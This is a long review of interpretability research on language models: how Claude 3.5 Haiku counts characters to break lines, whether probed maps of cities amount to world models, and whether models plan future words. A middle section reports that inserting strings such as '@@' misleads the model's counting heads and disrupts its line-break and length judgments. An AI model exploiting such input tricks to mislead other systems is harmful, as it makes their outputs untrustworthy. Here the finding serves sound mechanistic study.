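The activation at each line break encodes the width of the line that has just ended. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare this width with the current count, and they call them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After the researchers passed these directions through one boundary head's query and key matrices, the similarity rose to nearly 1, with each count matching a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

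The boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is almost as long as the previous one. Because the match depends on the difference between the two lengths, the same head works for any line width. The model's own weights compare two positions by how far apart they are, which is required for a position to count as a coordinate. The experiments on latitude never showed the model making this kind of comparison.

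Haiku combines several boundary heads to estimate how many characters are left in the line, because one head isn't precise enough. For example, head 0 in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The heads have different offsets and are each most sensitive over a different range, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the values. This estimate lies on another curve, mostly in two dimensions.

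### Will the next word fit?

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond to the approaching end of the line regardless of the next word. Later features respond only if the likely next word is too long for the remaining space. In the example, one such feature raises the score of the line break and lowers the score of "aluminum". Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the approaching end of the line and a feature that promotes "aluminum". Other features suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

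This decision is easy because, near the end of the model, the room left and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so adding them together doesn't mix them up. If each had a single direction, the activation would be (8, 9) for "aluminum" and (8, 4) for "tin", where the first number is the room left and the second is the word's length. The model could then subtract the room left from the length with one dot product, and should break the line if the result is positive. The result is 1 for "aluminum" and −4 for "tin".

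Gurnee and colleagues fitted a dividing plane of this kind to average activations and tested it on real text. In 91% of comparisons, it scored a position that needed a line break higher than one that didn't. Some of the errors occur because Haiku doesn't always predict the next word correctly.

### A word that comes after the break

To decide whether "aluminum" fits on the line, the model has to anticipate the word before writing it. The next token is the line break, and "aluminum" follows, so a representation of the later word influences the earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues call "aluminum" the planned next word.

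Anticipating one word is much less demanding than holding a goal several words ahead, and whether it counts as planning depends on the definition. "Aluminum" is the most likely word after "also called", so the model would compute it even if the text had no fixed width. The model doesn't have to store the word, because it can compute it again from the same text after the line break. But in the carrot couplet, "rabbit" would be an odd first word for the second line, so the model would have to keep it available while writing the six words before it.

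Gurnee and colleagues found no sign that Haiku adds up the probabilities of all the words that are too long for the line and gives the total to the line break, a method that wouldn't require singling out a word. Haiku's predictions at the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The researchers didn't work out what happens when several words of different lengths are likely, or when the next word consists of several tokens.

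The model can also use a line break to rule out candidates for the next word. Some features encode how much room remained when a line ended. If 8 characters were free, the next word can't be "tin", because it would have fitted on the previous line.

### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the count by setting its main dimensions to zero at a single early layer. The loss rose substantially only where the correct next token was a line break. They compared this effect with that of deleting random subspaces of the same size. Deleting a subspace can also remove unrelated features that share it, but the small effect on other tokens suggests this wasn't a serious problem.

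They then changed the count in the aluminum prompt by adding the average activation for a chosen new count and subtracting the average for 42. They applied this edit at "called" in three adjacent early layers. To keep the counts consistent, they also set the count at the preceding word, "also", to 6 less than the new count. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar edit to the model's estimate of the room left also changed its line-break prediction.

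This is better evidence that the model uses the encoded number than the edits to city coordinates, where the model may have responded only to the change of country. A character count has no obvious category like country that could explain the result instead. The edit also changes a decision that depends on the count, and the model is not asked to state the count. However, both substitutions used the same prompt.

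### Inputs that mislead the counter

If Haiku uses particular attention heads to count from the last line break, then diverting their attention from that line break should disrupt the count. While examining what else these heads do, Gurnee and colleagues noticed that they sometimes attend to the string "@@" instead of the previous line break. This string appears in git diffs, which list changes to code, and marks a point where it could make sense to restart the count.

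Researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. It also affected the model's answers to explicit questions about length. When the model had to choose the shorter of two pieces of text, it seemed to measure the one containing "@@" from that marker onwards.

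Any odd string might have disrupted the prediction, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most moderately lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few strings, mostly code-related ones such as ">>" and "}}", lowered it much more. The more a string diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction. Code-like strings may also disrupt the prediction by making the model less likely to treat the text as wrapped prose. That explanation is less plausible for the "@@" result, because the researchers predicted it from what the heads were doing elsewhere.

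### The count in open models

Anthropic hasn't released Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters. It measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and how well a linear probe could recover the character count at the best layer.

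| Model | Correct line breaks (%) | Best probe R² | Layer of best probe | Variance in three components (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9 | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8 | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1 | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3 to 19.7, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8 |

The stronger models represent the count along smooth curves, and Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B also have features that respond to a limited range of positions. The layers where the count is clearest come later than in Haiku. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 model does far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more.

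How easily the count can be decoded from a model can be a poor guide to how well the model breaks lines. The count is slightly easier to recover from the smaller of the two Pythia models, but the larger one gets nearly twice as many line breaks right. The smaller model may be worse at a later step, such as comparing the count with the line width.

T-Tech also fitted a period to the stronger models' curves and got about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width. Principal components of smoothly varying data often look like waves that fit the range of the data, which here was 150 characters, so the fitted period doesn't show that the models count in cycles of that length.

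T-Tech only read activations, whereas Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. This model represents the count along a helix-like curve at layer 5. Deleting the curve's three main dimensions sharply increased the error in where the model broke lines, at every width they tested, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. This confirms in an open model that line breaking depends on the dimensions that contain the count. The experiment didn't test the boundary heads or the comparison with the next word, and the main evidence for those still comes from Haiku.

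Todd and colleagues then tried to improve the model by training it to place its counts closer to a perfect helix, without training it on where lines should break. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced the error to 4.6, but barely changed how well the counts fitted the helix. When they copied only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. A closer fit to the helix therefore can't account for most of the improvement, and both kinds of training must have changed something else that the model uses to break lines.

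## Are these maps a model of the world or a trace of word statistics?

Latitude is a property of places on the Earth, whereas a character count is a property of the model's input, and Llama-2 was trained only on text. Gurnee and Tegmark presented their maps as evidence in a dispute over what such a model can learn. One view is that it learns a huge collection of correlations between words. The other is that, in compressing its training text, it learns a compact model of whatever produced the text, which Gurnee and Tegmark call a world model.

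Gurnee and Tegmark favour the view that the maps are a model of the world, but claim only that Llama-2 has "basic ingredients of a world model". They accept that a map of positions isn't a dynamic causal model, and conjecture that the maps underlie a fuller causal model that Llama-2 uses for inference and prediction.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had little doubt about the results but sharply disagreed with the argument. The abstract he was replying to claimed "literal world models", a phrase missing from the current version. He objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a program can place each pair close together without having a map. He also pointed out that the published map puts dozens of cities in the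 Atlantic. Marcus thinks a model of the world has to support reliable answers to new questions.

This objection combines a claim about where the map came from with a claim about what the model can do with it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### A map from three newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether cities that are close together also appear in similar texts. They counted how often each word appeared in each paragraph of samples from three American newspapers, with 3 to 5 million words per newspaper. They then used Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA) to compress these counts to 300 numbers per word. Two words get similar numbers if they appear in similar paragraphs, even if they never appear together.

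Louwerse and Zwaan computed the similarity of every pair in a set of 50 large American cities, then used multidimensional scaling to turn the similarities into positions. This method arranges points on a plane so that dissimilar items are far apart. For example, dissimilarities of 3, 4 and 5 between three cities fix their relative positions, because only one shape of triangle has sides of those lengths. Fifty cities have 1,225 pairs but only 100 coordinates, so errors in individual pairs partly cancel out.

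The table gives the correlations between the resulting positions and the real ones. The last row is for 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a sheet of paper with no borders.

| Source of the positions | Longitude | Latitude | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
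| Web text, direct co-occurrence | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Students | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but the newspaper maps are poor. Even the best correlation, 0.61, accounts for only 37% of the variance in longitude. For the web text, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities appeared within five words of each other instead of using LSA. That corpus was about 250,000 times larger than the newspaper samples, yet the map was no better. Comparing the contexts of two cities evidently extracts far more information from a given amount of text than counting how often they appear together.

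A method that reconstructs a map only from the distances between places can't distinguish the map from its mirror image, because both have the same distances. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) also notes that analysing text this way gives only relative positions. A linear probe avoids the problem because its labels specify which way is north.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge this earlier research but note that it covered at most a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their own R squared of 0.864 for American places corresponds to a correlation of about 0.93. But their probe learned from thousands of correct coordinates, while Louwerse and Zwaan's method used none, so the gap doesn't measure how much better Llama-2's map is.

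The method also works for a fictional place. Louwerse and Benesh (2012, *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*) found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' longitude and latitude in Middle-earth. General knowledge of the Earth could not have helped, because the books describe a fictional geography.

### Frequency instead of content

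These studies leave open whether the maps come from what the texts state about places or only from which names appear together. Avery, Goldstone and Jones (2020), in *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, separated the two with invented maps of 20 towns. For each map they generated 10,000 short statements, such as "A is north of B" or "A is near B". In one version every pair of towns appeared equally often, while in the other nearby towns appeared together more often than distant ones.

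Given these texts, LSA and three newer word-statistics methods recovered the map in 23 of 24 tests when frequencies depended on distance. When frequencies were equal, they succeeded in only 2 of 24, although the compass directions were enough to sketch the map. For randomly scattered towns and compass directions, the correlation for GloVe, a widely used word-vector method, was 0.88 with distance-dependent frequencies and 0.06 with equal ones.

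The failure is understandable because these methods largely ignore word order, so they treat "A is north of B" and "B is north of A" as the same. Avery and colleagues also report that a different kind of program, which stored each statement separately and compared towns by their relations to other towns, could reconstruct the maps regardless of the frequencies. A transformer takes word order into account, so it could in principle also learn from the content of the directions. We therefore can't assume that Llama-2's map has the same source as LSA's, even if the two look alike.

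### Why the months form a circle

More recent theory derives the shape of a representation from the frequencies. Karkada and colleagues, whose theory describes the years as a sum of waves, start from a measure of how much more often two words appear near each other than they would by chance:

$$M = \frac{2(r - 1)}{r + 1}$$

Here *r* is how often the two words appear near each other, divided by how often they would by chance. *M* is 0 if they appear together as often as expected by chance, 0.67 if twice as often and −0.67 if half as often. Simple word-embedding models learn vectors whose dot products approximate *M*.

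The theory's main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that *M* depends only on the distance between two words on some underlying scale. January and February, for example, appear together about as often as November and December. To see why this leads to a circle, suppose that *M* for two months *d* months apart is cos(2π*d*/12), so that it is highest for the same month and lowest for months half a year apart. Now place the months evenly around a circle, with month *i* at angle $\theta_i$. The dot product of two of these points is

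$$\cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

which is exactly the value required. Real co-occurrences don't follow a single cosine, but any pattern that depends only on the gap between months is a sum of cosines with one, two or more cycles a year. Each adds a circle of its own, and the slowest one usually dominates.

To test whether the circle comes from sentences that mention two months, Karkada and colleagues set *M* to zero for every pair of months before computing the vectors from English Wikipedia. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are also seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a smaller test with only the months and ten highly seasonal words, the circle again appeared without any month-to-month co-occurrences.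 It didn't appear when number words replaced the seasonal ones.

A map of Texas might therefore survive even if no sentence mentioned both Dallas and Austin, as long as enough other words vary with location. The two sides of the dispute also overlap. In Karkada and colleagues' account, a hidden variable, the time of year, affects how often all these words appear, and the vectors recover that variable. The time of year is part of the process that produced the text, and Gurnee and Tegmark use "world model" to mean a model of that process.

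The vectors also reflect features of the text unrelated to the calendar. In word embeddings, the curve of years has kinks around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at length. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because the model processes years one digit at a time.

### From American states to the night sky

Karkada and colleagues tested geography less thoroughly than time. They assumed that the co-occurrence of two American states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres, and chose the strength and rate of the decline by eye. They compared the predicted principal components with those of word embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. In all of them, the main components varied slowly across the map, as predicted. But they made the comparison only visually, for 48 states and no cities, and left out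 Gemma's first component, which mostly distinguished states with two-token names from the others.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and compares predicted vectors with actual ones. For months, the cosine similarity between the two averaged 0.96, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, it was 0.98. Because the predictions use average co-occurrences from the same texts that produced the vectors, a close match mainly confirms that the co-occurrences are nearly symmetric.

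Their test on the night sky is closer to geography, because stars have known positions on a sphere. Using only four astronomy books (131,000 tokens), they recovered positions with an average cosine of 0.55 and a median of 0.68. The median corresponds to an angle of 47 degrees, so the map was rough, but it was about as accurate as a perfectly symmetric model would be with so little text. In five of seven language models, they also found the pattern the theory predicts for a sphere, a series of increasingly fine waves across its surface.

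The proofs don't cover language models, which adjust a word's activation to its context. In Gemma, the circle of months becomes more regular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Karkada and colleagues removed co-occurrences only from the data for word embeddings. To show that the same statistics cause the geometry in a language model, researchers would have to train one on edited text.

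### What a statistical origin leaves open

Even if the theory is right and Llama-2's whole map comes from word statistics, the map could still be accurate and the model could use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, learned to count characters by predicting text, and it compares the count with the line width.

People can learn maps from text too. Louwerse and Benesh found that people who had read Tolkien's books located the cities of Middle-earth much as people who had memorised a map did. Estimates based on word statistics matched the readers' answers better than the map learners', which suggests that the readers had absorbed some of the same patterns. It seems reasonable to say that these readers had a map, even though they learned it from sentences.

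The cities in the Atlantic are also weaker evidence than Marcus suggests. A probe that minimises squared error pulls uncertain predictions towards the average of its training data. For cities on the American East Coast, that average is probably to the east, so the probe itself may be what places them in the ocean. People's mental maps also have systematic errors. Louwerse and Zwaan cite a 1978 experiment in which people misjudged whether Reno is farther west than San Diego. Reno is farther west, although most of Nevada lies east of California.

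Ernest Davis, a computer scientist whom Marcus consulted, objected that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, when the two ends meet. But Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict longitude on that scale, so the objection doesn't show how Llama-2 represents longitude. A probe for positions on a three-dimensional globe would be a fairer test.

Marcus's argument about how a model uses its map is stronger. LSA yielded a map of American cities in 2009, but it only compares words and can't plan a journey, so a decodable map isn't enough for a world model. To count as having one, Llama-2 must use its coordinates to do something LSA can't. Edits to its activations provide better evidence of this for dates than for places.

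### Distances, routes and altered maps

Davis proposed testing whether the model uses the positions a probe decodes by asking it for the distance between a city the probe puts in the Atlantic and one it places correctly. If the model uses the decoded positions, its answer should be wrong by a matching amount, which Davis thinks very unlikely. A correct answer would count against the model using those positions, but it would leave open whether the model has better coordinates that the probe distorted or remembers the distance from its training text. Using pairs of obscure towns would make memorization less likely, since few texts state the distance between them. Changing a town's position in the activations and checking whether the model's answers about its distances to several other towns change consistently would help with both problems.

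Marcus suggested a test with invented maps, in which the model has to work out whether a journey between two countries must pass through a third. *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* describes a related case study from 2023, in which GPT-4 tracked the locations of rooms and correctly drew them with connecting lines. This is some evidence that a language model can assemble a layout from text, but it is a single case. It also doesn't show whether GPT-4 used coordinates internally or would use a stored map of the Earth in the same way.

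Avery and colleagues' design could be adapted to test both where a map comes from and whether the model uses it. Researchers could train a language model on text about an invented country. The text would mention distant towns together more often than neighbouring ones, but every statement about direction and distance would be correct. Co-occurrence and the statements would then support different maps. If the decoded map matched the statements, co-occurrence alone couldn't explain it. The researchers could then ask the model for a route that no sentence in the training text describes, and change a town's encoded position in the activations to see whether the route changes.

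## When does a readable future word count as a plan?

Claude 3.5 Haiku already represents "aluminum" at the word "called" in the line about atomic number 13, even though a line break has to come first. Other researchers have looked for such anticipation further ahead, in ordinary prose and across whole responses, and some call what they found planning. Most of their evidence comes from probes or similar methods, which on its own shows only that the future text can be decoded.

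### The next few words, the next paragraph, the whole response

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover upcoming text from a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" has to lead to "New", the next token. They wanted to know whether "York" could also be recovered from it.

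They first trained linear models to predict the later token from the activation. They also copied the activation into GPT-J as it processed an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", to see whether the model would continue with "New York City". Ready-made prompts like this worked less well than prompts of ten artificial tokens, which they trained separately for each layer to extract as much information as possible.

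The trained prompts, used with an activation from a middle layer, recovered the token after next in over 48% of cases. A baseline built from counts of word pairs was right in 20.1% of cases, and the linear models did only a little better. At layer 14, when the activation came from a token that starts a lower-case word, the better linear model was right 26% of the time and the trained prompt 52%.

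Pal and colleagues measured the 48% only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which are easier than average. The trained-prompt method also supplies the tokens between the activation and the target word. To test for "York", the experimenter inserts the activation, appends "New" and checks what GPT-J predicts next. Some of the successes therefore come from "New" rather than the activation, so the 48% should be compared with the word-pair baseline.

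Success also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. The method recovered the token after next 26% of the time when GPT-J's confidence was below 30%, and 95% of the time when confidence was above 90%. Long names like "New York City" don't explain the result, because accuracy on names of several tokens was 44%, slightly lower than overall.

According to Hanna and Ameisen, Pochinkov looked much further ahead by taking the residual stream of a model about to start a new paragraph, inserting it into another prompt and trying to read off the new paragraph's topic.

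Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, went as far as the whole response. They saved a model's activations for a prompt, let the model answer, and trained small neural networks to predict six properties of the answer from the activations:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question after explaining its reasoning
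- whether its answer is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim is correct

The experiments used four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The probes predicted all six properties better than random guessing, and usually still did so on a different dataset for the same task.

Random guessing is a weak comparison here, because a lot about the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone. A hard maths problem needs more steps than an easy one, and the model is more likely to get it wrong. A probe that detected only difficulty would therefore do well at predicting both the number of steps and whether the answer is right. Dong and colleagues note that the information builds up over the layers, and argue that it must therefore come from learned computation and not from simple statistical correlations. But later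 layers also represent the content of the prompt better than the first layer does, so we should expect a build-up in either case.

They also applied the probes at points within the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as a global plan, then a stretch of word-by-word writing, then renewed clarity. But they trained the probes at the end of the prompt, so the dip could equally mean that the model stores the same information in a different form while writing.

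One of their results weakens a strong interpretation of the others. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models gave estimates that had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the instruction-trained models did only slightly better. The probes could read the length from the same models, so the models contained information about length that they couldn't report.

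### Eight tokens ahead in ordinary text

Ma and Rui's control experiment in *Where's the Plan?* suggests that exact words are readable only a short way ahead in most text. They had three open models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They then trained linear probes at every layer to predict the token each model would write *k* positions later, and counted a probe as correct if the token was among its top five guesses.

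Accuracy fell steadily as *k* increased. At eight tokens, no layer of any of the three models did better than always guessing the most common tokens. In couplets, where the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, the probes at the line break did far better. The models therefore don't encode the eighth word ahead at every position in a text, or at least not in a form this kind of probe can find.

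That last condition matters because a linear probe trained on 1,000 passages can hardly learn to recognise a rare word. The control also tests only for exact tokens. A model could represent that the next paragraph will be about bridges without representing any particular word in it, so the result doesn't conflict with the findings of Pochinkov or of Dong and colleagues.

### Why training could produce it

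It may seem odd that a model trained to predict the next token should store anything about later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain it from the way training assigns credit. Training changes the weights along the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the loss. The model uses the same weights at every position, but we can pretend for a moment that each position *i* has its own copy, θᵢ. If ℓⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, the gradient of the total loss is

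$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* improve each position's own prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* arise because position *j* attends to what position *i* computed, so training on an error at *j* also adjusts the computation at *i*. In a couplet, a poor prediction of "rabbit" during training can change what the model learns to compute at the line break. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with *j* = *i* and 2,016 with *j* > *i*, though these counts don't measure how large the terms are.

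The second kind of term could train the model to compute things now that are useful only later, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. But a model may also help its later predictions without being trained to do so. If it works out that a passage is about chess because this helps predict the next word, the same information will help predict later words. Wu and colleagues call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In both cases a probe would find information about the future.

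### Training a model that gets no credit for the future

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained models with the second kind of term removed, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still learn how best to use, at later positions, everything that earlier positions computed, but no correction passes back to the earlier positions. The myopia gap, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much the ordinary model gains from pre-caching.

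They first built an artificial task where pre-caching should help. The model reads a series of random numbers *x*, each with a switch *z* that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is 0, the model repeats the current number. When it is 1, the model has to add the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if its first layer computes the sine of the current number at every position, even though that sine is useless for the current output. The second layer then only has to collect ten stored sines and add them. Without stored sines, it would have to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines at once.

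The table shows the errors of the two kinds of model, scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The second column shows the chance that none of the next ten outputs will depend on a given sine.

| *p* | Chance the sine is never needed | Error, ordinary training | Error, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
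| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The myopic models barely learned the task. In the ordinary models, linear probes could recover sin(10*x*), where *x* is the current number, after the first layer. The probes could not have computed this value from *x*, because *x* and sin(10*x*) have almost no linear relationship. Transformers can therefore learn to store a value for later even when they will need it only about one time in ten.

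Real text gave a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Using the earlier text therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the gap of 0.12 between ordinary and myopic training is about 6% of that. The myopic model did better at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but fell behind later on.

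Even if the gap is small, the model could be giving up a lot of accuracy on the next token to gain slightly more on later ones. To check, the researchers trained another model that received the ordinary model's activations for all earlier positions and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. They conclude that GPT-2 mostly leaves "breadcrumbs", meaning that what it computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

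They then fine-tuned eight Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. These models had already gone through ordinary training, so the myopic versions started with whatever pre-caching they had learned, and the figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's. All the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, too short for a model to prepare for a distant paragraph. The trend suggests that models of the size people use today pre-cache more than GPT-2 did, but we can't tell from it how much more.

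### A mistake that training forgives

In pre-training, the model receives the correct preceding text from the training document at each position, even where it would have written something else. Hanna and Ameisen, citing a 2024 paper by Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that this method, called teacher forcing, reduces the pressure to plan.

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model that hasn't represented "accountant" by the word "is" may well give "a" a higher probability than "an", because "a" is far more common. If the model were generating the sentence itself and wrote "a", it would then need a different noun. In training, the document supplies "an" anyway, and the model can predict "accountant" from there. Bad planning therefore raises the loss on "an" but not on the rest of the sentence.

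Models still face some pressure to plan, because a model that anticipates "accountant" will predict "an" better. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that in reinforcement learning a model can continue from its own output, so an early mistake makes what follows worse. They hypothesize that models trained this way face more pressure to plan.

### Stricter definitions

Under Dong and colleagues' definition of response planning, a model has planned a property of its answer if a probe can predict that property from the prompt's activations. Later definitions all require an effect on the output.

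Maar and colleagues count merely representing a later word as forward planning, but call it "successful" only if it meets two further conditions. The representation has to influence the later word, and the words in between have to make that word more likely. Researchers can measure the second condition by deleting the last word of a line, along with everything before the line. If the condition holds, a model should still tend to supply the planned kind of word.

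Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as forward planning only if it causes the model to output a particular word or concept more than one token later. For backward planning, it must also cause the model to write text that licenses the word, as "an" licenses "accountant" and rules out "bookkeeper". They admit that licensing is hard to quantify when the text in between would suit many words.

Haiku's "aluminum" has been shown to meet only half of this standard. The representation of the word helps to produce the line break, which is the backward part, but nobody has shown that it also makes Haiku write "aluminum" afterwards.

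The definition also divides cases differently from Wu and colleagues' distinction. Pre-caching means storing something that doesn't help with the present prediction. A representation of "accountant" that helps to choose "an" does help, so even a myopic model could learn it. A small myopia gap is therefore evidence against storing words for later, but hardly counts against backward planning.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a procedure that they could run on many prompts. They work with single features from a sparse autoencoder. A candidate feature must promote the future word, meaning that the word ranks near the top when they convert the feature's direction into scores for every token. They then subtract the feature at an early position and let the model write the text again. The subtraction must change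 the next token, change at least one token between that one and the future word, and remove the future word from the output.

The researchers call it improvisation when a feature promotes the word but matters only immediately before the model writes it. They label a case "can't say" if the word already appears in the prompt or if subtracting the feature turns the output into nonsense.

The three required changes aren't independent. A different next token may take the text in another direction, and the future word will then disappear whether or not the model had planned it. The "can't say" category covers this case only if the new text makes no sense. It would be more convincing to insert a different word and find that the model leads up to it, because text that had only been diverted would be unlikely to reach the word the experimenter chose.

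### Counting in twos, and the capital of Texas

Hanna and Ameisen's counterexamples, the model that only counts in twos and the sentence about Austin, do not meet these definitions for different reasons. In the counting model, a probe at "2" can predict the "8" three tokens later.

An intervention can be misleading here too. Suppose the model computes each number from the one before it. If an experimenter replaces the activation at "2" with the one from "10", the model will write 12, 14 and 16, so the edit has changed a token three places ahead. But the edit affects the later numbers only through the numbers already written. If the experimenter changes the "12" back to "4", the model returns to 6 and 8. Nainani and colleagues' first criterion excludes this case, because the relevant feature at "2" promotes "4" and not "8". With the other definitions, researchers need to check that the activation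 still affects the later word when the words in between stay the same.

"The capital of Texas is Austin" would pass that check, because an early representation of Austin can affect the later word while "is" stays the same. It therefore counts as forward planning but not as backward planning. Nainani and colleagues' test wouldn't count it as planning, because the subtraction wouldn't change the next token. But it doesn't fit their description of improvisation either, because the feature has its effect well before the last moment.

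Whether the Texas example counts as planning depends partly on English grammar. A model might look up "accountant" at the word "records" in exactly the way it looks up "Austin" at "Texas". But only "accountant" needs a matching article ("an" rather than "a"), so the early lookup can affect the words before the answer only in that sentence. When a model shows no backward planning, it may lack the ability, or the sentence may have no earlier word that depends on the answer.

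### Can the decoded animal be changed?

Hanna and Ameisen also tested one of Dong and colleagues' six properties, the choice of animal in a story. They took the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories and asked models to add a sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals, usually 600 or more, and trained probes on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

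The probes largely reproduced the original finding. For Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer after the first. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. Two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the others stayed below 0.5.

They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at its last token, at all layers, with those from the other prompt. If the model took its choice of animal from that token, it should have switched to the other prompt's animal. Every model did so in fewer than 10% of cases. The animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. There were three other common animals to choose from, so an edit that merely disturbed the choice might produce roughly this pattern.

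This is good evidence that the information at the last token isn't enough to determine the animal, but it doesn't prove that the information plays no part. The patch left the rest of the first prompt in place, so the model could still attend to the original story when it chose an animal. Hanna and Ameisen accept that several features might act together, in which case an experimenter would have to change them all. Llama-3-8B was also the only one of Dong and colleagues' models in the test, and the patch worked better on it than on the other models.

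They have a second reason for doubting that the models plan the animal. One continuation read "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't point to a fox in particular, and the backward condition probably fails too.

Dong and colleagues could reply that they claimed only what the probes show. By their definition, the animal is planned as soon as it is decodable, and a failed patch doesn't change that, so the disagreement is partly about what "planned" means. But they also suggest that their findings could help people control what a model generates, which requires the model to use the information. The patching experiment did not test the other five properties. Response length is perhaps the most interesting of these, because a model could use an expected length throughout its answer, for instance to decide how much detail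 to give.

### A target is not a search

Even the strict definitions of planning are weaker than the word's usual meaning. Hanna and Ameisen start from the ordinary idea of planning as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. But a model can satisfy both of their conditions without comparing any alternatives.

In chess, knowing that the goal is checkmate is not enough to choose a move. The player also has to consider how the opponent might answer each move and what would be possible after that. *Where's the Plan?* cites a 2024 study by Jenner and colleagues as mechanistic evidence that a chess-playing network learned to look ahead.

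Writing a couplet involves no opponent, and many different lines can end in "rabbit". Once a model has stored the word, it may only need that word to raise the scores of phrases that often lead up to it. This would count as forward and backward planning under every definition above, but it would involve no search. Storing two possible rhymes at once wouldn't involve search either, unless the model also worked out the consequences of choosing each one.

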